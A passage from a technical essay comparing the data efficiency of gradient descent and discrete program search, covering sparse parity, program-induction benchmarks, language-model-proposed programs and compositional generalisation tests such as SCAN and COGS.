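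The bound becomes informative again for larger problems. With a secret set of 50 bits among 100, it gives about 74,000 examples even at 32 bits, while a search needs fewer than 300. But the proposition covers only one weight per example. An ordinary training step uses each example to compute gradients for all the weights, and most training passes over the same examples many times. So the proposition can't establish that ordinary gradient descent needs millions of examples for the 10-bit task. That claim needs support from experiments and more specific calculations.

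### Gradient descent as a data channel

Precision matters because the small fluctuations in an average depend on the particular examples in the batch, so a learner that could measure these fluctuations exactly could recover the examples. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out when this is possible.

Suppose a learner queries what fraction of a batch of four examples starts with a 1. The true fraction must be 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, so if the learner receives 0.70 with an error below 1/8, exactly three examples start with a 1. The learner can then query longer and longer prefixes, choosing each next bit at random in proportion to how often it occurs. Once only one example in a batch matches, the learner can read off the rest of its bits. This gives it a complete random example to pass to any algorithm, including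 one that searches for programs.

Abbe and colleagues prove that SGD on a suitable network can simulate any learning algorithm this way, as long as the batch size times the rounding step is less than 1/8. That allows batches of up to 31 examples at 8 bits of precision and about 500 million at 32 bits. SGD can do no more than a statistical query learner once the batch size exceeds the inverse square of the rounding step (about 65,000 at 8 bits) by a logarithmic factor.

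The small-batch simulation wastes data because it keeps drawing fresh batches to extract one example. Abbe and colleagues also prove a version for gradient descent that uses the same m examples at every step. With a rounding step below 1/(8m), gradient descent can match any algorithm that learns from m examples, apart from a small additional error. For 140 examples, 11 bits of precision are enough. So there is a network on which gradient descent would learn the 10-bit parity from about as few examples as an exhaustive search.

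The proofs build a special network that nobody would find by ordinary means. Its structure and starting weights already contain the algorithm to be simulated, and gradient descent only delivers the data to it. The result rules out a general theorem that gradient descent always needs more data than program search, but it implies little about a standard network that starts from random weights. Smolensky's answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn had the same limitation.

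### What ordinary networks do with parity

Gradient descent can learn small parities with ordinary networks. Barak and colleagues trained 15 network designs, including standard two-layer networks, on parities with 2 to 4 secret bits among 10, 20 or 30, using batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. In every combination, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 attempts. A transformer also succeeded with batches of at least 16.

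Their explanation starts from small correlations in the average gradient. One example is a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1. The bits are written as +1 and −1, so the label is the product of the secret bits. For the loss they use, the gradient for weight i is minus the average of the label times bit i, counting only inputs whose bits add up to zero or more. If bit i is in the secret set, multiplying the label by it cancels it from the product and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. Otherwise, the result is a parity of k + 1 bits. Whether the bits add up to zero or more usually correlates more strongly with the smaller parity.

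With two secret bits among five, the gradient is exactly −0.1875 for the weight on each secret bit and +0.0625 for the weight on each of the other three. One step of gradient descent therefore raises the weights on the secret bits and lowers the others. A single unit can't compute the parity, but a network with enough units can use these differences to find the secret bits and then fit the label.

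The differences shrink quickly as the problem grows. For 10 secret bits among 101, the same calculation gives gradients of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ for the right bits and a tenth of that for the others. Bringing the fluctuations below this difference would take hundreds of trillions of random examples. The calculation covers only one unit and one set of starting weights, so it isn't a lower limit for all networks, but it is a better reason than Proposition 1 to expect ordinary training to fail on the 10-bit task.

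On the small problems, the number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k. Barak and colleagues describe this as close to the limit for statistical query learners, but the limit set by the data is much lower. With four bits among 30, about 60 examples are enough for an exhaustive search at error 1/4 and failure probability 0.01.

The weights on the secret bits grew steadily throughout training, but for most of the run this had no visible effect on the error. Accuracy stayed near 50% and then rose abruptly, which can look like a random search getting lucky. If the search were random, some of the million runs of one setup would have succeeded unusually early, but none did.

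Most of these experiments used fresh examples at every step, so longer training also used more data. Barak and colleagues also trained networks with weight decay for many passes over a fixed set of far fewer than nᵏ examples. The networks first memorised the examples and later learned the rule, as in the addition experiment. Part of the apparent need for data is therefore a need for more training steps, which repeated examples can supply.

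### Solving parity with algebra

An algorithm can also learn parity without searching through candidates or following gradients. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for positions in the secret set and 0 for the others, with all sums taken modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. The examples 110 → 1, 011 → 1 and 111 → 0 then give three equations.

- s₁ + s₂ = 1
- s₂ + s₃ = 1
- s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Subtracting the first equation from the last gives s₃ = 1. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the secret set is positions 1 and 3. This procedure is Gaussian elimination. For 100 bits, 110 random examples almost always determine the answer, and solving the equations takes roughly a million simple operations. The method works without using the fact that the set has ten members. In an experiment by Singhal and colleagues, a language model wrote code that solved a 10-bit parity this way.

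Elimination uses more examples than the 51 that identify a set of ten, but it avoids the search through 17 trillion sets. This is possible because parity is a system of linear equations, which is not true of most short programs. Elimination is also fragile, because even a small fraction of wrong labels makes some equations false, and combining the equations spreads the errors. Barak and colleagues note that researchers believe any method needs on the order of nᵏ steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent, to learn sparse parities from noisy labels. Noise affects averages much less, and SGD on parity tolerates randomly flipped labels.

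Parity therefore shows how much a learner can lose by discarding the exact relations between individual examples. It doesn't show that symbolic search is efficient in general, because the efficient method for parity is algebra, and someone had to recognise that algebra applied.

### Intermediate steps and easier examples

The difficulty can largely disappear if each training example lists the running parity after each secret bit, as well as the final label. For secret bits 1, 0 and 1, the running results are 1, 1 and 0. Each new result is the parity of the previous result and one more input bit. Even if the learner must find both among all the inputs and earlier results, there are fewer than 6,000 pairs to consider at each step. The typical correlation limit rises from about one in four million to about one in 77, which is large enough to detect in the gradient with a manageable number of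 examples.

In 2022, Wies, Levine and Shashua proved a general result about tasks that break down into a reasonable number of simple steps, each of which depends on only a few earlier results. If the training examples include the intermediate results, gradient descent can learn such a task with data and computation that grow only polynomially with the task's size, even if the task is unlearnable from final answers alone. At test time the network produces the intermediate results itself, much as in chain of thought.

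But someone has to supply those intermediate results. For parity, they almost reveal which input bits matter, because anyone can compare successive results and see which bit accounts for the changes. A comparison with program search should count this help, just as it should count a convenient primitive given to the search.

Experiments suggest that such help also matters outside parity. In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024) used a task in which a network follows a chain of matching words through a list and outputs each word's neighbour. They added two outputs partway through a network of 28 million weights and trained them to predict intermediate answers. This network reached 98% accuracy after training on 300,000 examples, whereas a network of 150 million weights without the extra outputs scored 0% with the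 same number. Adding the component tasks to the training data brought no clear benefit. Training on a component separately does not show the network where that component belongs in the whole task, as an intermediate answer does.

Providing easier whole tasks also helps. In 2025, Wang, Nichani and colleagues studied k-fold composition. The input contains k permutations, or ways to reorder a set of items, and the rule the network has to learn contains k more that are hidden. The network must follow an item through a chain of all these permutations, alternating between the given and hidden ones. If the training data contain only full-length chains, a statistical query learner limited to a polynomial number of queries needs a sample size that grows exponentially with k.

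Gradient descent on a transformer can learn the task from only polynomially many examples if the data also includes shorter chains. Wang, Nichani and colleagues proved this both for training that moves from short chains to long ones and for training that mixes all lengths from the start. Short chains give a stronger signal about the hidden permutations, and the network can then combine the pieces it has learned. A chain of eight steps consists of two chains of four, so the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of k.

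The same composition can thus be practically unlearnable or fairly easy to learn, depending on what else is in the training data. A result about learning parity from final labels alone doesn't apply directly to a language model, whose training text includes worked solutions and problems of many lengths. But that text may not contain suitable easy cases for every skill.

### A theorem about puzzles that are slow to solve

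Thomm and colleagues give a different argument, which doesn't depend on averages. They use puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as finding values that make a logical formula true. For example, "(A or B) and not A" is true only when A is false and B is true.

1. The training set contains a single example, a formula with exactly one solution.
2. The test asks for the value of each variable in that solution.
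3. A patient learner solves the formula during training, stores the solution and passes the test from one example.
4. Researchers believe that solving large formulas of this kind takes more than polynomial time. A learner that trained quickly and then answered quickly could not pass the test in general, because it would amount to a fast way of solving the puzzles.

Thomm and colleagues turn this limit on time into a limit on data by assuming that a network memorises each example in a fixed number of steps and that training does nothing useful after that. The total computation is then proportional to the number of examples times the number of operations needed to run the network. If a puzzle takes 10¹² operations to solve and training on each example uses about 10⁶, the network needs about a million examples.

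Their informal theorem states that there are many series of tasks, ordered by difficulty n, on which such networks either fail the test or need more data than an optimal learner by a factor of any chosen power of n. The training example is a formula and the test questions ask for its solution, so the test is out of distribution. The theorem also assumes that the network is too small to solve the formula when it answers, and that any extra training examples come from a process too quick to solve it for the network. Thomm and colleagues prove a related limit on computation for tests from the same source as the training data, assuming that a version of RSA encryption is secure.

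The theorem's weak point is its assumption about memorisation. In the addition experiment, the general algorithm kept growing long after the network had memorised its training sums. Barak and colleagues saw similar delayed learning with parity. Both networks did the additional computation through repeated passes over the same data, which the theorem excludes by assumption. The theorem's hypothetical learner also needs a long computation, taking as much time on the puzzle as the best known method. The theorem therefore gives an advantage to any learner that can compute for a long time on a few examples, whether it searches through programs or keeps adjusting weights.

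## What happens when gradient descent and program search get the same task?

Gradient descent and program search are hard to compare because they usually work on different problems in different languages. To avoid this, *TerpreT* (Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues, 2016) introduces a language for describing a program-induction problem once and giving it to several methods. The description is an interpreter, such as a simple processor, with its instructions left blank. Each method must fill them in so that the interpreter reproduces the same 5 to 16 input-output examples.

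Three of the methods treat filling in the blanks as an exact constraint problem. One uses integer linear programming and another solves a logical formula. The third, Sketch, finds a program that fits some of the examples, looks for a case where it fails, adds that case to those examples and repeats the process.

The fourth method is gradient descent. It can't make small changes to a discrete instruction, so it replaces each blank with a set of probabilities. Suppose a blank is "add" or "subtract" with probability 1/2 each. For the inputs 5 and 2, the interpreter returns 7 or 3 with probability 1/2 each. If the correct output is 7, gradient descent raises the probability of "add", because that makes 7 more likely. At the end, picking the most probable option for each blank gives an ordinary program.

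Each solver ran once per task, for up to four hours. Gradient descent ran 2,400 times on most tasks (20 random starts for each of 120 training settings), and a task counts as solved in the table if any run succeeded.

| Kind of program | Gradient descent | Integer programming | Logic solver | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machine | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Logic circuit | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
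| Processor with branching blocks | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Assembly code | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Gradient descent beat two of the solvers on one of the branching tasks, but it succeeded in only one of 2,400 runs. It did worst on the circuits. The logic solver found the full adder, a circuit that adds three bits, in about two seconds. All 2,400 runs of gradient descent failed, and when Gaunt and colleagues allowed five times as many training steps, three succeeded. The examples covered all eight possible inputs, so more data could not have helped. TerpreT therefore tests whether gradient descent can find a program, not how many examples it needs.

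Gradient descent can get stuck even on a small puzzle. Some bits are arranged in a ring, the first bit is 0, and every two neighbours must be equal. A solver can deduce that the second bit is 0, then the third, and so on. Gradient descent starts with a random probability for each bit and adjusts them all at once. Suppose it has settled on 0 for bit 4 and 1 for bit 6, and let p be the probability that bit 5 is 1. The method scores bit 5's agreement with its two neighbours as (1 − p) × p, which is highest at p = 1/2. Bit 5 therefore stays at 1/2, and its neighbours stay where they are because changing either one would not improve its agreement with bit 5.

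Gaunt and colleagues prove that the number of such dead ends grows exponentially with the size of the ring. From random starts, gradient descent always solved a ring of 4 bits, but it solved 8 bits in 53% of runs, 16 bits in 14% and 32 bits in none. Careful tuning raised the rate for 32 bits to 70%, but no setting they tried solved 128 bits. Gradient descent failed on the parities in the previous section because the gradient contained too little information about the answer, but here it has all the information and gets stuck between partial answers that don't fit together.

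These results apply to gradient descent on programs that have only the parts they need. In a smaller circuit problem, it succeeded in 36% of runs with exactly the two gates it needed, and in 60% with three. Spare gates also helped gradient descent with the full adder, although they slowed Sketch down. An ordinary neural network has far more parameters than it needs, so its training may avoid many of these dead ends.

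### A pointer task and its parts

Thomm and colleagues trained transformers with the LLaMA architecture from scratch and measured how many examples a network needs to learn a task when it is also learning all of the task's parts. Their main task is the word-matching task from the previous section. A short input might be "ab xy cd7ef mn3op ab4cd qr8st".

1. Start at "ab" and output the word to its right, "xy".
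2. Find the longer word that begins with "ab". This is "ab4cd", so output its neighbour, "qr8st".
3. That word ended in "cd", so go to "cd7ef" and output "mn3op".
4. No word begins with "ef", so stop.

The real inputs contain dozens of words, and the neighbours also form a chain, so it is easy to follow the wrong one. The sub-tasks were copying a list, copying it backwards, following the chain without the neighbours, and a verbose version that outputs both the chain and the neighbours. A network with 150 million weights learned these sub-tasks almost perfectly, but needed far more data for the full task.

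| Examples of the full task | Accuracy with the sub-tasks in training | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0% | not reported |
| 300,000 | not reported | 0% |
| 500,000 | 93% | 74% |
| 750,000 | 95% | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 97% | 98% |

Thomm and colleagues describe a million examples as roughly ten times what all the sub-tasks need together. That is right for the three basic sub-tasks, which had 100,000 examples in total, but the verbose version had another 100,000, and including it halves the ratio to five. The ratio also depends on the target accuracy, since half a million examples already gave 93%. Each figure comes from one training run, so the gap between 93% and 74% is only weak evidence that the sub-tasks helped.

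Results on other tasks were similar. A second pointer task needed almost ten times as much data as its sub-tasks. Finding the largest sum of non-adjacent numbers in a list took 200,000 examples for 99% accuracy, compared with 25,000 for the step-by-step version. Accuracy on multiplication reached only 77% after 1.6 million examples, even though the network had learned to add and to multiply by a single digit.

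The network did better in the other direction. After training on the full pointer task, it needed only 8,000 examples to reach 92% on the verbose version and 50,000 to reach 99%. It had probably learned something like the parts by learning the whole, so the inefficiency may lie more in how it learns a combination than in what it finally learns.

For comparison, Thomm and colleagues wrote a discrete learner that solves the pointer task after seeing a single example. Its program is a table with 121 entries, one for each pair of recent results, and each entry specifies which of eight actions to take next. The table has about 10¹⁰⁹ possible settings. The learner changes entries, keeps changes that get more words of the answer right, and starts again when it gets stuck.

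However, the learner is given a test for whether a match has failed and eight actions, including "go to the matching word", "go to the left neighbour", "go to the right neighbour" and "output the current word". The network receives a string of characters and has to learn what a word is, where its neighbours are and what counts as a match. With the actions supplied, most of the task is a loop of five steps: fetch the last output, go left, match, go right and output. There are only 8⁵ = 32,768 five-action sequences, and the learner gets partial credit for each correct word.

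The network also had help, since it saw 200,000 examples of the sub-tasks, but nothing in its training marked them as operations it could call. The discrete learner could do almost nothing except call them. The comparison therefore shows how little data a system needs to recombine parts it can already call, but not how much data a discrete learner would need to discover those parts.

Thomm and colleagues also gave the pointer task to GPT-4, which got 0% even with a description and worked examples in the prompt. When it could write and run code, it got 19%. In 20 answers they inspected, it never tested its program on the solved examples in its prompt. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, reached 70% in late 2024 with a description of the procedure. These models are now old, but GPT-4's failure to test its programs is instructive, because checking programs against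 examples makes program search reliable.

### Programs proposed by a language model

Singhal and colleagues added that check, using the method described earlier. GPT-5 saw 100 labelled examples and wrote up to five Python programs. The researchers used another 100 examples to choose one program and 10,000 new examples to score it. There were 13 tasks, most with inputs 100 symbols long. Every task had a yes-or-no answer, so guessing gives 50%.

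The 14 baselines used the same 200 examples. They included standard statistical methods, networks of 1 to 1.7 billion weights trained from scratch or fine-tuned, and language models of 30 to 33 billion weights with all the examples in their prompts.

| Task | Best baseline | GPT-5's programs |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of 10 secret bits | 54.0% | 100% |
| Balanced brackets of two types | 54.0% | 100% |
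| Palindromes | 87.1% | 100% |
| Whether a 100-digit number is prime | 61.8% | 100% |
| Whether the number plus 47 is prime | 65.4% | 80.6% |
| Parity of the input's SHA-256 hash | 54.0% | 50.1% |

More data did not help on ten-bit parity. A network with 75 million weights fitted 100,000 examples perfectly but stayed near chance on new ones, which agrees with the earlier calculation that the signal in the average gradient is far too weak at this size. With training examples of length 10, GPT-5's programs for 3-bit parity and for finding a fixed pattern still worked perfectly on inputs of length 100, while the trained networks fell to chance.

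The method depends on how often the language model proposes a good program. If a fraction p of its proposals are good, the chance that at least one of five is good is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. This is 97% when p is one half, but only about five in a million when p is one in a million, and p would be far smaller still for random strings of Python. So the five-program limit was enough only because GPT-5 concentrated its guesses on the right kind of program.

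The last two rows of the table show what those guesses depend on. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that the output looks random. A short Python program can compute the label, and 100 examples would be plenty to confirm it. But the examples give no clue to what the program is, so the only way to find it is to guess. The "plus 47" task adds only three characters to the primality program, but it replaces a famous concept with one that has no name. GPT-5's accuracy fell to 80.6%, which suggests that its guesses depend on how familiar a rule is as well as how short it is.

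This makes it hard to treat the result as evidence that program search works better than gradient descent. GPT-5's own weights come from gradient descent on a vast amount of text, which surely includes parity, palindromes and the Miller–Rabin test, the standard primality test that it used. The figure of 200 examples doesn't count any of that training data. The experiment is better described as comparing gradient descent on a huge general dataset, followed by a very small search, with gradient descent on the task alone.

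But memory can't explain everything, because Singhal and colleagues chose the ten parity bits at random. GPT-5 had to work them out from the examples, although the method for doing so is in any linear algebra textbook. The general training also serves every task that anyone later gives the model. Someone with 200 examples and access to GPT-5 would clearly do better to ask it for a program.

The main comparison also used much weaker models as baselines. GPT-5 wrote programs, while the smaller models predicted labels directly, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of writing and checking code from the benefit of using GPT-5. It would help to test GPT-5 predicting labels without code, and a 30-billion-weight model writing programs for the same checker.

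The advantage also disappeared on tasks without a short exact rule. Singhal and colleagues tried five ordinary datasets on subjects such as income and diabetes, and disguised the numbers so that GPT-5 could not recognise them. GPT-5's programs were the most accurate on one dataset and slightly behind the best standard method on the other four. That is a respectable result for code written from 100 examples, but far from the large advantage the programs had on parity.

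### Gradient search over a learned language

TerpreT used gradient descent to search a language that people had written. The Neural Language Interpreter, a network from Macfarlane and colleagues, first learns its language and then searches it.

It builds on the Latent Program Network, an earlier system by Macfarlane and Bonnet. In that system, an encoder compresses a task's examples into a single list of numbers, which works as the program. A decoder then uses the list to predict the output for a new input. At test time, the weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts the list until the decoder reproduces the given examples.

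This search helped very little with new combinations. It raised accuracy from 18% to 29% on new pairings of operations that had each appeared alone in training. It scored 3% on shifts longer than those in training and 0% on shorter ones. Each program is represented as a single point, and the decoder does the same amount of computation for every program, so there is no obvious way to run one operation after another.

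The Neural Language Interpreter replaces the single point with a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a learned vocabulary of 512.

1. The encoder reads each input-output pair and produces a sequence of vectors, one for each position in the program. It averages these over the pairs.
2. At each position, it turns the average into probabilities over the 512 tokens. In training, it adds random noise and slowly lowers a setting called the temperature. At first each position is a blend of many tokens, and later it is close to a single token.
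3. A second network, the executor, applies the tokens one at a time. It takes the current list and a token and returns a new list. The same weights handle every step, and a special token leaves the list unchanged so that programs can be shorter than the maximum.
4. Training hides one pair, infers a program from the others and measures the error on the hidden pair. Gradient descent uses this error to adjust both networks, and a small penalty discourages the use of many different tokens.
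5. At test time, the search starts from many noisy copies of the encoder's guess. It changes the token probabilities by gradient descent until the program reproduces the examples, and the executor then runs that program on the new input.

The network learned its own meanings for the tokens. After training on left shifts of one to five places, it used token 231 for a shift of one and token 476 for a shift of two. For a shift of eight, which it had never seen, the search found a program with four copies of 231 and two of 476. That program is correct, but four copies of 476 would have been shorter.

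The network handles new combinations well with search and very badly without it. Macfarlane and colleagues removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered. The full system averages 97% accuracy over the three tests. Accuracy fell to between 1% and 5% when they removed the step-by-step executor, the discrete tokens or the pressure towards definite values in the executor's intermediate lists. It fell to 24% without the token that does nothing, and to 76% without the noise in the encoder. Removing the penalty on extra tokens made only a small difference.

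So the recombination depends on both the search and a structure the designers chose, in which a program is a sequence of discrete steps and the same executor runs each step. A variant of the older system that had discrete tokens but no step-by-step executor reached only 20% on new pairings, even with search. Training is also sensitive to how quickly the temperature falls. When it reached its final value within 1,000 training steps, the network failed even on the shifts it was training on, whereas 10,000 steps or more gave perfect accuracy.

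This success doesn't extend to data efficiency. Training used 100,000 batches of 512 tasks, or 51.2 million tasks counting any repeats, and each task contained several input-output pairs. For the test on longer shifts, all the tasks came from five programs. A few pairs were enough for a new program at test time, but only after the network had been trained on about ten million tasks from each of the five old ones. On the DeepCoder tests, training used 102.4 million tasks, drawn repeatedly from a smaller dataset. The paper gives that dataset's size as 11.6 million tasks in one place and 2 million in another.

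The search also takes a lot of compute, about 800,000 gradient steps for each task with a new pairing of operations. With 20 known operations, there are only 400 two-step programs, and a discrete search could try them all almost instantly. But someone would have to supply the operations for that search, whereas the network learned them from examples.

The learned language is also limited. A token can't take a number as an argument, so there is no general "add k", and programs can't branch. TerpreT's processor programs could take arguments and branch, which is partly why they were hard to find. It is not yet known whether gradient search would still work in a learned language that rich.

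### What discrete search costs

Discrete search did not scale to a harder problem in TerpreT, despite Sketch's perfect score on the easier ones. Gaunt and colleagues asked for assembly code that merges two sorted lists into one. Any programming student can write this, but there were about 10¹⁰³ possible programs, and none of the four methods found a correct one from five examples in 40 hours.

The choice of language can matter as much as the method. Sketch took 17 seconds to solve one list problem in assembly code and 5,493 seconds in the language of branching blocks, although the two languages can express the same programs. With real problems, somebody has to choose a language before knowing what the solution looks like.

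DreamCoder (Ellis et al., 2020) tries to learn the language in which it writes programs while solving tasks. It starts with a few primitives and a collection of tasks and repeats three stages.

1. It searches for programs that solve the tasks, with a neural network suggesting which primitives to try first.
2. It looks for fragments that its solutions share, rewriting the programs where necessary to expose them, and adds useful fragments to its library as new primitives.
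3. It trains the neural network on solved tasks and on made-up tasks generated from the new library.

In one experiment, DreamCoder learned to sort lists by building up a library of functions. It first found a function for the largest element, then used it to build one for the nth largest. With these in the library, a short program could sort a list by collecting the largest element, the second largest and so on. Ellis and colleagues estimated that brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find the same program from the original primitives.

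Learning a library this way is close to what Chollet means by program-centric abstraction, and it needs only a modest number of tasks. But a fragment can enter the library only after the search has solved some tasks without it, so the tasks must include easy ones that lead up to the hard ones. The shorter chains of permutations in the previous section helped gradient descent in the same way. Learning a library can also take a lot of computation. DreamCoder took about five days on 64 processors to rediscover standard ways of processing lists, starting from little more than the basic operations of 1959 Lisp.

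Learned libraries don't solve the problem of perception. If the words in the pointer task were photographs, the discrete learner would need a function for reading letters before it could start. Gradient descent is much better suited to learning that function, as it is for Chollet's handwritten digits. A search that demands an exact fit also works poorly with blurred or mislabelled images.

Houdini, which Valkov, Chaudhuri and others published in 2018, divides the work between program search and gradient descent. To count the fives in a list of handwritten digits, for example, a symbolic search chooses a program structure, such as "apply a recogniser to each image, then add up the answers", and gradient descent trains the recogniser inside it. The search uses types to rule out structures that make no sense, such as adding an image to a number. Houdini then stores the trained recogniser in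 a library, where later tasks can reuse it.

Houdini still needs people to write the operations that join networks together, such as "apply to each item". It may also have to train a network to test whether an arrangement works, while a discrete search over lists can test a candidate program in a fraction of a second.

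## Do trained networks generalise to new combinations of known parts?

Thomm and colleagues' networks needed far more data to learn the pointer task than to learn its parts, but their training data included the full task. Tests of compositional generalisation are stricter because researchers leave some combinations out of training completely. The best-known is SCAN. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) used it to train recurrent networks, which read and write one word at a time, to translate commands into actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. "Opposite" means two turns before the action, while "around" means four turns with the action after each.

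A command is either one phrase, such as "jump left twice", or two phrases with "and" or "after" between them. The grammar allows 102 phrases, which makes 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands. Because the language is small, we can calculate how much of it the training data cover in each test.

| Commands held out of training | Share of all commands in training | Accuracy on held-out commands |
|---|---|---|
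| A random fifth | 80% | 99.8% |
| A random 96% | 4% | about 93% |
| A random 99% | 1% | about 5% |
| All that need more than 22 actions | 81% | 20.8% |
| All that combine "turn left" with other words | 94% | 90.3% |
| All that combine "jump" with other words | 63% | 1.2% |

The share of commands used in training matters much less than which commands they are. A random 4% of the commands still contains each phrase about 16 times on average, so the test mostly consists of new pairings of familiar phrases. In the "jump" test, the network trained on 63% of the commands, including "jump" by itself and the other verbs in all their combinations, but it almost never got "jump twice" or "jump left" right.

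"Turn left" was much easier because its action also occurs in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", whereas the JUMP action occurred only as the answer to "jump". The training data don't determine what "jump twice" means, because a language with different rules for jumping would produce the same data. Lake and Baroni therefore added a few commands that combined "jump" with other words. Accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38% with 8 such commands, 78% with 16 and 88% with 32. The network needed few extra examples, since 32 is only 0.4% of the 7,706 held-out commands, but it still made errors that a learner that had found the rule would not make.

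Its errors were odd too. In one typical run of the "turn left" test, the network translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". A small English-to-French translation test gave a similar result. Lake and Baroni added 1,000 copies of "I am daxy", with an invented French equivalent, to the training data. The network then translated "he is daxy" correctly but failed on seven other sentences, including "you are daxy" and "I am not daxy".

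*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN doesn't necessarily require strong generalisation. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tested new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right", rather than new verbs, and found considerable generalisation but still no sign of systematic rules. According to Hupkes and colleagues, convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones, but their errors were also unsystematic. On a different task, *Memorize or generalize?* (2018) found that some recurrent networks reached a compositional solution and others of the same design did not, depending on minor factors such as the order of the training tasks.

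### COGS and CFQ

Two later tests use more natural language. COGS, which Kim and Linzen published in 2020, asks a network to translate English sentences into logical formulas. "The puppy slept" becomes a formula with a puppy, a sleeping event and a link marking the puppy as the one who sleeps. The network trains on about 24,000 sentences, in which a word such as "hedgehog" may appear only as a subject, and the test then uses that word as an object. Kim and Linzen's networks were nearly perfect on new sentences of the familiar kinds, but the best scored only 35% on the new combinations.

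CFQ, by Keysers and colleagues (2020), tests whether networks can turn questions about films into database queries. One question asks whether a person was "a director and producer" of a film. They split the questions so that each word and grammatical rule is about equally common in training and test, while the combinations differ as much as possible. About 80% of the dataset's questions are in training, though the number of possible questions has no fixed limit. The first networks tested averaged below 20% on these splits, compared with over 95% on a random split. *-CFQ* (2020) enlarged the dataset and found that more training data kept helping, but the new combinations remained difficult at every size.

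### Failures that came from training choices

Some of these scores were too low because of how researchers had trained the networks. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, found that in the original COGS experiments, training stopped when accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence levelled off. By then that accuracy was close to 100%, so it couldn't show whether the network was still improving on new combinations. Training for longer, with no other change, raised the COGS score from 35% to 65%. Further adjustments, including a different scaling of the numbers that represent words and positions, raised it to 81%.

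Networks failed on SCAN's long commands for a different reason. A network ends its answer by writing a stop marker. Standard transformers number the positions in a sequence, and because no training answer was longer than 22 actions, they learned to write the marker too early on longer ones. Csordás and colleagues instead used relative positions, which record how far apart two words are. When training included answers of up to 26 actions, a transformer with relative positions and the same weights in every layer scored 100% on the longer ones.

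With the original limit of 22 actions, the same transformer scored only 20%, perhaps because some phrases were too long to appear in training. "Jump around left thrice" takes 24 actions, as do seven similar phrases with other verbs and directions. Of the 3,920 test commands, 3,144 (80%) contain at least one of these eight phrases. A network that failed on all of those commands and answered the rest correctly would score 20%.

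Scores at other limits fit this explanation. With a limit of 24 actions, only 8 training commands contain one of the missing phrases, and the transformer scored 12%. With a limit of 25, 200 commands do, and it scored 71%. With a limit of 26, 712 do, and it scored 100%. So Csordás and colleagues had largely solved the length problem, and most of the remaining errors came from failing to combine "around left" with "thrice" without having seen an example.

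Networks may generalise less well than the improved scores suggest, because most of these datasets have no separate set of new combinations for tuning. Without such a set, researchers can end up tuning a network to the test itself. Csordás and colleagues raise this problem and recommend that future datasets include one.

### What each remedy was given

The simplest remedy is to add examples of the missing kind, as Lake and Baroni did with "jump". In 2020, Jacob Andreas proposed a way to generate them automatically. His program swaps fragments that occur in similar surroundings, so "she walks home" might yield "she runs home" if the two verbs share other contexts. The test examples are then closer to what the network saw in training, but only because Andreas built in the assumption that words with similar surroundings are interchangeable.

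A second approach gives the system the grammar. The system in *Compositional Program Generation for Few-Shot Systematic Generalization* (Klinger, Liu and colleagues, 2023) scored 100% on SCAN's length and "jump" tests with 14 training examples, or 0.07% of all the commands, and 100% on COGS with 22.

1. An ordinary parser uses the supplied grammar to group the words as "jump left", then "twice".
2. A dictionary translates "jump" as JUMP and "left" as LTURN.
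3. Each grammar rule has its own module, which learns a pattern for copying its inputs. The module for a verb with a direction learns to reverse their order, giving LTURN JUMP. The module for "twice" learns to write its input two times.

The system learns these copying patterns by gradient descent, so gradient descent doesn't always need thousands of examples. But the system has very little left to learn, because it is given the grammar and has a separate module for each rule. For COGS, Klinger and colleagues also supplied the dictionary, which lists the roles that go with each type of verb, such as who eats and what gets eaten. They used the grammar to choose the examples too, going through the training set from the shortest sentence upwards and keeping those that introduced a new grammatical type. A transformer trained for SCAN's length test gets about 17,000 examples but none of this help.

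In *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* (2020), Nye, Solar-Lezama and colleagues used a network that proposes a complete set of rules from a handful of examples, rather than supplying a grammar for each language. Ordinary software checks whether the rules reproduce the examples, and if they don't, the network proposes another set. One of the test languages has rules like these.

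- "dax" means red, "wif" means green and "zup" means yellow.
- "x fep" means x three times.
- "x blicket y" means x, then y, then x again.
- "x kiki y" means y, then x.

The instruction "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep" therefore gives three red circles, then one yellow, one green and one yellow. "Kiki" puts the output of "dax fep" before the output of "zup blicket wif".

The system received 14 examples in this language and scored 98.75% on new instructions. When Nye and colleagues made it accept the network's first proposal without checking, it scored 37.5%, so most of the success came from the search. The system could also handle much longer instructions, because a correct set of rules works at any length. But the researchers had fixed the format of the rules and trained the network on many random languages in that format. The system also solved SCAN, for which it needed about 150 to 210 examples,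 according to the comparison by Klinger and colleagues.

Meta-learning uses similar training without written rules. The network practises on thousands of small languages in which the same words have different meanings. "Dax" might mean red in one language and blue in the next, so memorising its meaning doesn't help, and the network must work it out from the examples in its input. An early version of this method scored only 25% on the 14-example language. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published a much stronger version in *Nature*, which used a transformer and matched people's accuracy on a similar test.

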